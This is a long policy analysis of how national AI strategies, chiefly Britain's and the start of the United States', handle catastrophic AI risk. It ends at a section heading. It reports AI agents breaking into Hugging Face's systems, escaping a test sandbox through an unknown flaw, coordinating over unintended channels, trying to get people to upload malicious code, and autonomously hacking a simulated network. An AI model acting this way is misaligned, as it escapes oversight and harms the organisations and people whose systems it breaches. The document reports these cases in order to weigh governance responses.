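# How national AI growth strategies treat catastrophic risk

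## What national AI strategies are, and how to tell whether they take catastrophic risk seriously

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for developing, adopting and governing artificial intelligence, together with the budgets and follow-up documents used to carry it out. Governments began issuing these plans in the late 2010s. Mauritius adopted one in 2018 and the Netherlands in 2019. Much of their content is about growth, such as where to build data centres, how to get small firms using AI and how to train enough engineers. Some also discuss the risk that the most capable systems could help kill large numbers of people or escape human control. It is often hard to tell from the text alone whether that discussion affects the rest of the plan.

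### What goes into a strategy, and who writes it

The OECD (2026), an intergovernmental body for economic policy, drew up a worksheet for governments to assess their own AI policies, and it gives a fair idea of what national strategies usually contain. It has more than eighty questions under six headings: compute, research, adoption, skills, data and governance. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and the questions on it cover subsidised access to processors and national programmes to expand capacity. The research questions cover multi-year grants, tax incentives and finance for young companies. Those on adoption are about help for small businesses and the use of AI in public services, while those on skills range from primary-school lessons to visas for foreign professors. Most of the regulatory questions come under governance, including those on risk-management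 rules, incident reporting and redress for people harmed by AI systems.

The worksheet has separate questions on whether a country has a strategy, whether the strategy assigns responsibilities and timelines, and whether it has a multi-year budget line. One question covers mechanisms to identify AI systems that may pose national security risks, and another covers safeguards for agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. No question mentions frontier models, biological weapons or loss of control, so a government could mark every item "implemented" without having considered any of them.

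A ministry for science, digital affairs or the economy usually writes a country's AI strategy, and few countries have only one document. The Netherlands is typical. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026), a study for the Dutch foreign ministry, lists an October 2019 action plan for competitiveness, a 2024 "vision" for governing generative AI responsibly, and a forthcoming strategy for AI diplomacy. Heijmans and colleagues think the country still lacks a structure for coordinating this work across government. In Britain they found an investment plan, a playbook on safe use of AI in the public sector and a roadmap for compute, all from the first seven months of 2025, as well as a state institute that studies how AI systems might escape control. France divides its AI mandates among existing bodies. Members of the European Union also share the Coordinated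 Plan on AI, which aims to mobilise at least €20 billion a year in combined investment by 2030, according to the European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report*.

These documents differ on AI risk because different people wrote them, for different readers and at different times. An investment plan is partly meant to attract companies choosing where to build, and discussing mass casualties would not help with that. A security agency writes for people who defend networks. The Dutch plan dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Anyone who quotes a country's "position" on AI risk therefore has to say which document it comes from and when it was written.

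### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because that boundary moves, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and foreign experts, defines the term by capability and sets no threshold of size or computing power. Few countries have a company that builds such models, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reach similar capabilities after a lag. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, measured that lag at six to ten months in its internal evaluations. It has since found a narrower gap in cyber capability, though it cautions that open models may not match the most recent advances at the frontier.

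Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes or enables harm on the scale of mass deaths, the collapse of critical systems, or a lasting loss of human control.

One kind of catastrophic risk is misuse, in which someone uses AI to attack computer networks or to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. It remains hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds novices back.

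Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct them. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose evidence ends before December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises an assessment of the incident by forty experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. They found that three conditions had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The incident ended, and the panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that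 AI will stay controllable.

The remaining part is the failure of critical systems such as power, water, payments and hospitals, because AI inside them goes wrong or someone uses AI to attack them. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Cyber chief* of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. Any of these risks counts as catastrophic only if the harm is large in scale, which excludes misuse such as a forged invoice and critical-system failures such as a crashed hospital rota.

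Strategies often use the word "safety" to cover biased decisions, deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video of real people), breaches of privacy and lost jobs as well. These harms are real, and the evidence for some of them is firmer than the evidence for loss of control, much of which comes from laboratory studies and theory. But measures against them do little to prevent catastrophe. For example, a public register of government algorithms will not show whether a model can help a novice grow a pathogen. The meaning of other terms also varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "systemic risks" for the effects of widespread AI use on things like employment and personal autonomy, whereas the EU's AI Act uses the phrase for models that pose risks of large-scale harm. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and Heijmans and colleagues suspect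 that the government wanted to avoid appearing to judge free expression, which might have irritated the US government.

By late 2026 governments no longer have to rely on forecasts for at least the cyber part of this risk. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), dated 1 December, describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ones, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, did so only in April. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2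 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the test does not show that a member of the public could do the same to a real firm. So far, AI has changed the speed, scale and cost of actual attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited a new kind of weakness. Any national strategy finished before April predates this evidence.

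### The techno-optimist agenda and five stances on risk

A techno-optimist agenda is a policy programme based on the belief that faster AI development and adoption will bring large gains in growth and welfare. It usually relies on industrial policy, which uses public money, rules, land, energy and procurement to build up chosen industries. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of critical essays, surveyed such policies in several regions and found that they mostly promoted AI, often alongside weak regulation. One contributor, Max von Thun, argued that the wish for European champions had sometimes led policymakers to undermine the EU's own AI Act. The collection's main criticism was that public money would entrench a few large, mostly American companies, rather than that AI could cause a catastrophe.

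Optimism about the benefits does not settle what a government thinks about the dangers. An essay on the site Spill makes a useful separation between two questions that a strategy answers, how the state should govern AI and what it wants AI to achieve. Governments with much the same answer about growth take at least five stances on catastrophic risk:

- Safety is a condition of growth, because firms and the public will adopt AI widely only if someone they trust has tested it.
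- Safety rules are an obstacle, because they slow domestic companies while foreign rivals press ahead.
- Dependence on foreign AI is the greater danger, because a country that rents its models and chips from abroad can lose them and has little say over how they work.
- Development comes first, because slow adoption would prolong poverty and poor public services, which are certain harms and present ones.
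- Safety is an assurance to partners, which a government offers in return for the chips, capital or customers that it wants from abroad.

Britain, the United States, France, India and the United Arab Emirates illustrate these stances in that order, while China, South Korea and Japan put growth and safety into one programme. The stances match countries only loosely. Development first, for example, describes much of Africa as well as India. The OECD lists economic diversification, skills and domestic technological capacity as the common priorities of African strategies, and the uses they favour include farming, health and education. A government can also hold two stances at once or move between them, and several changed course in the second half of 2026.

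### Five marks of incorporation

A government can easily state a position on catastrophic risk without acting on it. Five features help distinguish a strategy that incorporates the risk from one that only mentions it.

1. The strategy names the risk. "Safe and trustworthy AI" is too vague to count; the text has to refer to CBRN weapons, major cyberattacks, loss of control or the large-scale failure of critical systems.
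2. The risk has its own money, in a budget line distinct from general spending on AI or on digital trust.
3. An institution has access to models, so that people working for the state can test frontier systems in ways that an ordinary customer cannot.
4. There is a binding duty or power: the law obliges developers to do something about the risk, and an authority can enforce it.
5. Some growth decision changed because of the risk. The government delayed a project, attached a condition to a subsidy or refused a licence that it would otherwise have granted.

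Access needs its own mark because the most informative tests depend on it. The British institute could measure what the Astra models were capable of only with their safeguards off, and the public product comes with them on. But access may depend on a company's goodwill. Matt Davies, writing in the AI Now Institute collection in 2024, warned that the British institute risked becoming a provider of voluntary services to large incumbent firms. A legal power to require access removes that dependence, at least for companies the state can compel.

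A changed decision is the hardest mark to meet and to observe. Ministers rarely announce that they chose not to approve a data centre, so a lack of public evidence proves less here than it does for a budget line. This is still the most important mark for a techno-optimist agenda, because it is the only one that requires a government to give up some speed.

The invented country of Arvenia illustrates how a national AI strategy can name catastrophic risks but do little about them. In March 2026 its digital ministry publishes a ninety-page strategy. Page 71 warns that advanced models could help terrorists make biological weapons or could escape human control. The budget gives €3 billion to data centres, €400 million to skills and €15 million to "safe and trusted AI", but the €15 million pays for labelling deepfakes and checking welfare software for bias. A new AI Safety Centre has eleven staff,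 who test chatbots through a subscription anyone can buy. Developers have signed a pledge to behave responsibly, but the ministry cannot demand test results from them or stop a release. A foreign frontier developer gets its data centre, with cheap electricity, on the date the ministry had set before anyone drafted the warning.

Arvenia could still claim a strategy, a budget line, a governance body and a risk management framework on the OECD's worksheet. It would begin to incorporate the risk if it offered the cheap electricity only on condition that the centre's staff could test each new model, and then opened the site three months late because the tests were not finished.

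Real countries show a milder version of the same gap. The World Internet Conference report checked public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, and weaker in evaluation, compliance and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report warns against reading the results as a ranking, and it examined governance in general rather than strategies alone. Even so, it appears easier to set up an oversight body than to establish what it should check and whom it should hold to account.

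A government might defend a strategy that only mentions catastrophic risk as prudent while the science is unsettled. That uncertainty is a fair reason to hesitate over the details of a binding duty, but a much poorer reason to withhold money or forgo access to models, because testing is how a government would get the evidence it says it is waiting for. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the problem the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early risk ineffective or even harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave their societies exposed. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (July 2026) puts more weight on the danger of waiting, warning that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly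 capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

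## Safety as a condition of growth: Britain

British ministers under three prime ministers have argued that safety helps AI to produce growth. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which announced a funding package on 24 October, states this view most plainly: "The economic opportunities from AI will only be realised if" the country's firms, public services and infrastructure are "resilient to cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". Taken literally, this makes safety a condition of growth. In practice, the government has funded defences and growth at the same time. By early December 2026 it had imposed no binding duty on frontier developers to address catastrophic risk, and it does not appear to have slowed any growth measure because of that risk.

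### The case for the view

The argument starts with diffusion, the spread of AI through ordinary firms and public services. Much of what Britain hopes to gain from AI depends on people using it, and people use what they trust. In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons science and technology committee about the government's new growth plan. Kyle (2025) presented work on safety and public trust as the base from which the country could now harness AI. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September 2026, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, likewise wrote that seizing the opportunity "requires confidence in and understanding of the technology itself" (Narayan, 2026). Suppose a company offers a hospital manager an AI agent to run the appointments system. The manager cannot easily find out whether the agent will stay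 within its task, and the seller has an interest in saying that it will. If a public body has tested the underlying model and published the results, the manager has better grounds for deciding whether to buy the agent.

A country that runs more of its services on software has more to lose when the software fails. In late November 2026 an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, forced services offline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that there was evidence AI had assisted the attack, and that November had brought more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In April the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) had warned business leaders, in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, that new models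 could find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them, which had previously taken rare expertise. Automating a benefits office saves much less if attackers can shut the office down. The state also has an economic reason to pay for some of the defences. A firm that secures its network bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its customers and suppliers, so firms left to themselves tend to spend too little.

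Ministers also regard the ability to test frontier models as a national asset. According to Ahmed's *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (2026), Narayan said at the Labour Party conference in September that no other country was as well placed to do this work. The Treasury expects its security spending to give investors the confidence to build in Britain. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also hints at a new industry, AI verification, which checks whether developers' claims about how they built and tested a system are true. Some of the leading organisations in that field are based in Britain.

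All of this is a good argument for protecting the places where people use AI, but a weaker one for restraining the companies that build it. A bank may have good reason to trust the fraud-detection model it has run for a year, even while a laboratory elsewhere trains a system that nobody can control. Better hospital networks would limit the damage if such a system escaped, but they would not stop the laboratory from losing control of it. The Treasury's sentence mostly covers misuse and the failure of critical systems. The only phrase in it that might cover loss of control is "emerging AI-enabled threats".

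### Light rules and a promised bill, 2023 to 2025

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out a "pro-innovation" approach to AI in a white paper in March 2023. It asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, to apply five principles in their fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress. It created no AI regulator and proposed no immediate law, reasoning that a statute written too early might fit the technology badly and discourage companies. That November, Sunak hosted the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and launched what is now the AI Security Institute, but he also said that Britain would not rush to regulate. Britain therefore took up catastrophic risk earlier than most countries while legally requiring developers to do almost nothing about it, and this approach continued after his government left office.

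Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That July the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. No bill appeared. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, as ministers now planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

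Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the fifty recommendations in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, and Keir Starmer's government agreed to take all of them forward. Most concern computing power, data, skills, the use of AI in public services and support for British AI companies. Safety shares one section with regulation and assurance. In that section, Clifford wrote that the government must protect citizens from the "most significant risks" of AI and foster public trust without blocking what the technology could do. He recommended that ministers continue to support and expand the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, including its research on evaluating models. He also recommended that they fund regulators to build up expertise in AI and support the market for assurance tools. He described Britain's existing light regulation as a source of strength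 that the country should take care to preserve.

Clifford did not define the "most significant risks". None of his fifty recommendations would oblige a frontier developer to test a model, report an incident or hold back a release. In the section's boldest legal idea, he suggested that if regulators turned out to be too cautious, the government could set up a central body with a higher tolerance for risk and the power to license trials of AI products, overriding the rules of a particular sector. Ministers went further than Clifford on the institute. Their formal response to the plan promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for the licensing of frontier developers.

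A month after the plan came out, Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris, which about sixty countries supported. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with the harder questions of national security. Critics pointed out that the refusal aligned Britain with an American government that was attacking safety rules in general, but Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. The explanation that the text was too weak on serious risks would be easier to accept if ministers had then introduced the frontier bill. But they were still thinking about those risks. In a letter about the renamed AI Security Institute later in 2025, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that danger might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious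 users.

For the next year the public emphasis was on growth. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan One Year On*, a review from January 2026, describes faster stroke treatment in the health service, trials of AI tutoring in schools and a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to invest in and support British companies. Sovereign AI means domestic control of the models, chips or data that a country depends on. Ministers announced the money alongside £2 billion for quantum technology, in a press release titled *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*, shortly before it became a fund in April.

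### The change under Burnham

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at the cabinet table. The Hugging Face break-in and several other incidents happened that summer, and pressure on the new government built quickly. In July, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an opinion article in The House, told the government to prepare for the possibility that even the creators of the most advanced systems could not reliably control them.

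Narayan's statement of 7 September is the first full account of the new position. It describes incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. In one, an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels nobody had meant them to have. Some tried to get people to act in the real world, for example by uploading malicious code. All the incidents began in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately lowered, and Narayan thought that existing best practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. He also wrote that the affected organisations had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions. If both claims are true, the required standards were lower than best practice, which is a reason to raise them.

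Narayan ends the statement by promising that as Britain invests in the capacity to use powerful AI, it will "invest in parallel" in the capacity to understand it, control it and recover when something goes wrong. The funding he listed included £115 million in the Defence Investment Plan for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a government team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents. Nothing in the statement makes growth conditional on either programme, so "in parallel" describes British policy more accurately than "condition" does.

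Narayan does not give every catastrophic risk the same weight. At the Labour conference three weeks later, a journalist asked the minister about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that governments had to take such warnings seriously when they came from people inside the laboratories. But he was more focused on cyberattacks, and was also concerned about biochemical risk and models that go beyond what people ask of them. He said that turning these into a question of human survival required "logical loops" that were "quite significant and severe". He also called testing, which Britain is best known for, "good but clearly insufficient".

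In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) set out how the state should respond to AI. He said Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the early mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and in 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, initially with four inspectors. He concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as new laws. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he added, and he told AI companies not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that he also thought it "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyberattack like a recent breach of Australian healthcare systems.

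The Cabinet Office published the accompanying measures the same day. The government would extend two pilot schemes that had used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Officials would work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments normally plan for. Officials would also look at how organisations could report near misses.

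The measure closest to a legal duty is the government's statement on 12 October that it would "explore" strengthening parts of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider regime against AI-related risks, including loss of control. The bill, then in the House of Lords, tightens cyber security requirements for hospitals, utilities and similar services, extends them to data centres and to firms that run other organisations' IT, and gives organisations 24 hours to report a serious attack.

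That is a commitment to look into the matter, and it concerns the users of AI more than its makers. Suppose a water company lets an AI agent manage its pumps. A stronger regime might require the company to limit which systems the agent can reach, keep a way of switching it off, and tell the authorities if the agent gets round those limits. These rules would be useful and would count as an enforceable response to one form of loss of control, but they would fall on the water company and perhaps its IT supplier. The developer that trained the model would not have to test it for such behaviour before selling it.

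### What the October package buys

The Treasury's announcement of 24 October attached money to this position, four days before the Budget. Together with the report by Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, it gives these main items:

| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | £100m for a laboratory that applies AI to detecting biological threats; £65m for surveillance and medical countermeasures |
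| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | AI tools that look for weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Cyber defence by AI agents, including a £25m fund for British firms |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m extra | Investment in British AI companies, with a new focus on robotics and industry |
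| Sovereign AI procurement scheme | £60m | Research and development contracts |
| Local AI partnerships | £30m | Work with mayoral authorities |
| AI Economics Institute | £23m over three years | Research on AI and the economy |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18m | Skills in chip design |

The first four items come to £415 million and the other five to £191 million. The total of £606 million is consistent with the "more than £600m" that Stan reports. The Treasury adds £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs.

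Other totals are harder to reconcile. On the day of the Budget, Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put the funding for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million. A month later, the prime minister's office said that the Budget had provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The office gave no breakdown of the £500 million, which is £85 million more than the combined total of the four security items in the table. Its description also does not mention biosecurity, and without that money the items total only £250 million. Protection for schools, hospitals and councils may account for the rest, but the office gave no figure for it. It is also unclear whether the £165 million for biosecurity includes any of the £115 million that Narayan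 listed in September, so adding the two could count some money twice.

HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) opens by presenting resilience as a way to make the country "more secure and better off", applying the October argument to the whole economy. The separate items are more useful than the totals for judging how Britain treats catastrophic risk. They provide real money for two of the dangers, biological attack and cyberattack. The £65 million for surveillance and countermeasures would help against a dangerous pathogen whether or not anyone had used AI to design it, so it is a sensible purchase even for a minister who doubts the forecasts. Only the institute's £120 million and the incident-response programme from September have much to do with loss of control.

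### The institute's letter and the prime minister's answer

On 29 November 2026 the two directors of the AI Security Institute sent Burnham a four-page letter, and he asked them to publish it the next day. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) makes several claims of varying strength.

The directors' firmest claim is that AI companies are now using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". Although they "remain highly uncertain", they judged that, on the present course, AI could become more capable faster than people learn to oversee and control it, and that the harm could be significant. They were less tentative about current safety techniques,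 writing that these have significant limitations and that "there is no reliable evidence" they will be good enough for much more capable systems. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes their conclusion that progress could now be extremely fast, and that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only after it had begun.

The directors are unsure whether control will fail, but they can still be sure that nobody has yet shown how to prevent it. The lack of a proven method matters more to a government that has based its growth policy on confidence in AI. If Britain's own testers can find no reliable evidence that current methods will work on future models, they cannot honestly reassure the public about those models.

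Burnham answered on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons select committees. He read out the institute's central judgement, including the words "highly uncertain". The written version, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), omits those words but still says only that the world "could be" nearing a point where AI development involves little or no human input. In his own quoted remarks he was blunter, saying the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He also told the MPs that it was not "all doom" and he did not want to be alarmist.

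The prime minister also announced that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI with two jobs, helping Britain benefit from the technology and keeping its risks under control. Giving one committee both jobs could be important, because the same ministers will weigh the case for a data centre or a subsidy against any conflicting warning from the institute. They could also decide in private to put growth first, and the committee is too new for anyone to tell whether they will.

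Burnham called for international agreement on four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors. He wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt principles like these as a "Manchester Compact". He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI. For now he asked the companies to be transparent, and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

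The domestic measures were mainly about cyber security. Burnham ordered an investigation into the attack on the pensions department and a rapid review of cyber defences across Whitehall, and the government promised a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December. It also said it would pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with an amendment committing it to review whether the new rules should cover government services. Their omission was an obvious gap after the attack on the pensions department. Ministers have a separate plan for government systems, which Narayan said in September had £210 million in funding.

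The letter and the answer therefore address somewhat different problems. The institute warned that AI might advance faster than the ability to control it, a problem that begins inside a few companies. Most of the measures Burnham can require or has funded protect British organisations from the consequences. To address the problem within those companies, he relies on guardrails that other countries have not yet agreed to and on voluntary requests to the companies.

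### Why there is still no duty on developers

After the Hugging Face incident, a parliamentary committee asked ministers whether they still thought frontier companies' voluntary commitments were sufficient or were considering additional statutory requirements. Its letter, published by UK Parliament, also asked what reporting requirements existed for such incidents. ControlAI had already proposed in 2025 that Britain license frontier developers above certain thresholds of computing power and general ability. Under its proposal, a regulator would check models before, during and after development, and would prohibit some capabilities outright, including unauthorised self-replication and autonomous self-improvement. In September 2026, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from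 the British institute, which has no legal power to require access.

In several speeches and documents, the government has replied that law achieves little without people who understand what they are regulating, so Britain is building the expertise first. It also argues that the problem crosses borders. Narayan said in October that the open distribution of increasingly capable models means Britain cannot be "an isolated island", and the government wants technical standards that many countries can share. It has not ruled out legislation.

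The point about borders has some merit. The leading developers are mostly American, and a British statute could not stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model published elsewhere. It could still apply to companies that sell to British customers or do research in Britain, as Google DeepMind does in London. A limited duty would be better than none if companies did not respond by withdrawing their products, a risk that supporters of licensing should take into account.

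Narayan's historical comparison supports his case less well. The Factory Act of 1833 limited children's working hours and gave inspectors the power to enter mills and make rules, but there were too few inspectors to enforce it. The AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical experts but no law on frontier AI to enforce. By his own reasoning, Britain has built the kind of institution that was missing in the 1820s without the legislation that Parliament already had then.

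"Wherever necessary" also doesn't specify what would make legislation necessary. A minister might reasonably wait for clear evidence that voluntary commitments have failed, but the institute warned in its letter that proof of a sharp acceleration may come late, and a bill takes many months to pass. If the government accepts that warning, it has a strong reason to legislate now for at least the simplest duties, such as reporting serious incidents to the authorities and giving the institute access to new models, since neither depends on knowing in advance which safety technique will work.

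### Security spending as industrial policy

Another objection is that the security money is industrial policy under another name. The government's own language supports this objection. The Treasury said that the package would cut dependence on other countries while supporting "home grown businesses and talent". In the same announcement, Narayan promised that British chips and AI companies would "rebuild Britain's industrial strength". The Cyber Shield includes £25 million for British firms. Some of the pressure on the chancellor, John Healey, came from companies with an interest in the outcome. Two days before the Budget, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants* (Koopman, 2026) reported a call for a comprehensive sovereign strategy.

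Ministers acknowledge the double purpose. They argue that a country is less secure if it relies entirely on technology built overseas, so supporting domestic suppliers is part of security. This is plausible for cyber defence tools, which a foreign supplier could withdraw in a crisis, but less so for robotics start-ups, which have no obvious role in preventing a catastrophe. However, the government lists the extra £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund separately from the security items, so it is not presenting that money as safety spending.

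On the published figures, the charge of economic nationalism is mostly wrong about the security items. Of the £415 million, only the £25 million challenge fund is explicitly for building up British companies, though some of the rest will probably reach them through contracts. Medical countermeasures and a vulnerability centre would be worth having even if every supplier were foreign. The biosecurity laboratory doesn't fit the charge either, because two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, are to support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the public money for the laboratory. This support ties a flagship safety project to two of the companies whose models create some of the risk. The conflict of interest is limited, since the laboratory's job is to detect biological threats and not to judge its donors' products.

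The critics have a stronger case about which kinds of safety attract funding. A laboratory, a cyber centre and a testing institute all create jobs and expertise that a chancellor can announce in a Budget, while a power to delay a dangerous release creates neither and might annoy the companies Britain hopes to attract. A government that values safety for its contribution to growth will therefore find it easier to fund such institutions than to legislate for such a power.

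### Whether growth has had to wait

The new concern about catastrophic risk does not appear to have led Britain to drop or cut any growth measure. The Sovereign AI Fund got larger in October. Ministers have also opened a start-up fund whose aims include shorter hospital waiting lists and stronger cyber security, as described in the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. None of these announcements makes support depend on how a company handles catastrophic risk. The closest thing to such a condition is the plan to bring data centres under the cyber security bill, which would put duties and possible fines on an industry the government is eager to expand. But the duties concern the security of the site, so an operator could meet all of them while renting its processors to a developer that had done no testing.

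Supporters of the British view might object that if safety and growth support each other, a government can pursue both without slowing anything down. For most uses of AI that may well be right, and a hospital that waits for secure systems will probably be glad it did. It would no longer be right if capability advanced faster than control, as in the situation the institute described. More money for research would help, but the research might not finish in time, and then a minister who believed that growth depended on safety would have to hold something back. Narayan has told the companies what he expects of them in that case: "do not release the system". The government has not said what it would do if a company released it anyway.

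## Safety rules as an obstacle: the United States

Most frontier developers are American, which limits Britain's power over them. The US government has the most power over them, but since January 2025 it has mostly declined to use it. Officials in Donald Trump's second administration have argued that rules written against speculative dangers would slow American companies while China catches up. They have still worked to counter AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks, which they treat as matters of national security. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, the White House got six leading companies to promise internal controls and outside audits, but the promises are voluntary. In early December, developers' main legal duties to address catastrophic risk still came from the states, whose AI laws the White House had been trying to override for more than a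 year.

### The case Vance made in Paris

Vice President JD Vance set out this view at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, where he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". The law firm Mintz's summary, *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), lists his four priorities: keeping American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and making AI good for workers. In a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2025), Vance said the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety".

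Vance also told the audience that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, a government should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. If a law required $20 million of testing and paperwork for each new model, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of that revenue per model, while a start-up that had raised $40 million would spend half its money before it sold anything. The large company might welcome the law because it would keep the start-up out of the market.

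Early rules can also be based on the wrong measure of risk. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share their safety test results. The threshold was based on the assumption that danger grows with the size of the training run. Within about a year, developers had found that they could make models much more capable by letting them reason for longer before answering, which a training threshold does not measure. If Congress had put the threshold into a statute, changing it would have required another statute.

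Delaying AI harms people too. Vance said that a new industrial revolution would never happen "if overregulation deters innovators from taking the risks necessary", a remark quoted in *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI* from the government broadcaster VOA. If a rule delays a model that would have helped find a drug, the patients who go without the drug never learn what they missed, so politicians hear far less from them than from the victims of an accident.

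Competition with China turns the case against safety rules from an argument about growth into one about safety. If American rules delayed each new model by a year and a Chinese developer was nine months behind, the Chinese developer would take the lead. Other countries would start to run hospitals and ministries on models that American officials could not inspect. The United States would also lose its ability to spot new dangers early, because the most capable systems would no longer be American. The same capabilities would still exist, but companies that answer to an authoritarian state would control them.

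Supporters of free markets were delighted by the speech. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it for rejecting the precautionary principle, the idea that anyone introducing a technology should first show that it is safe. But Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, noted Vance's caveat that he did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

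### What the Action Plan keeps

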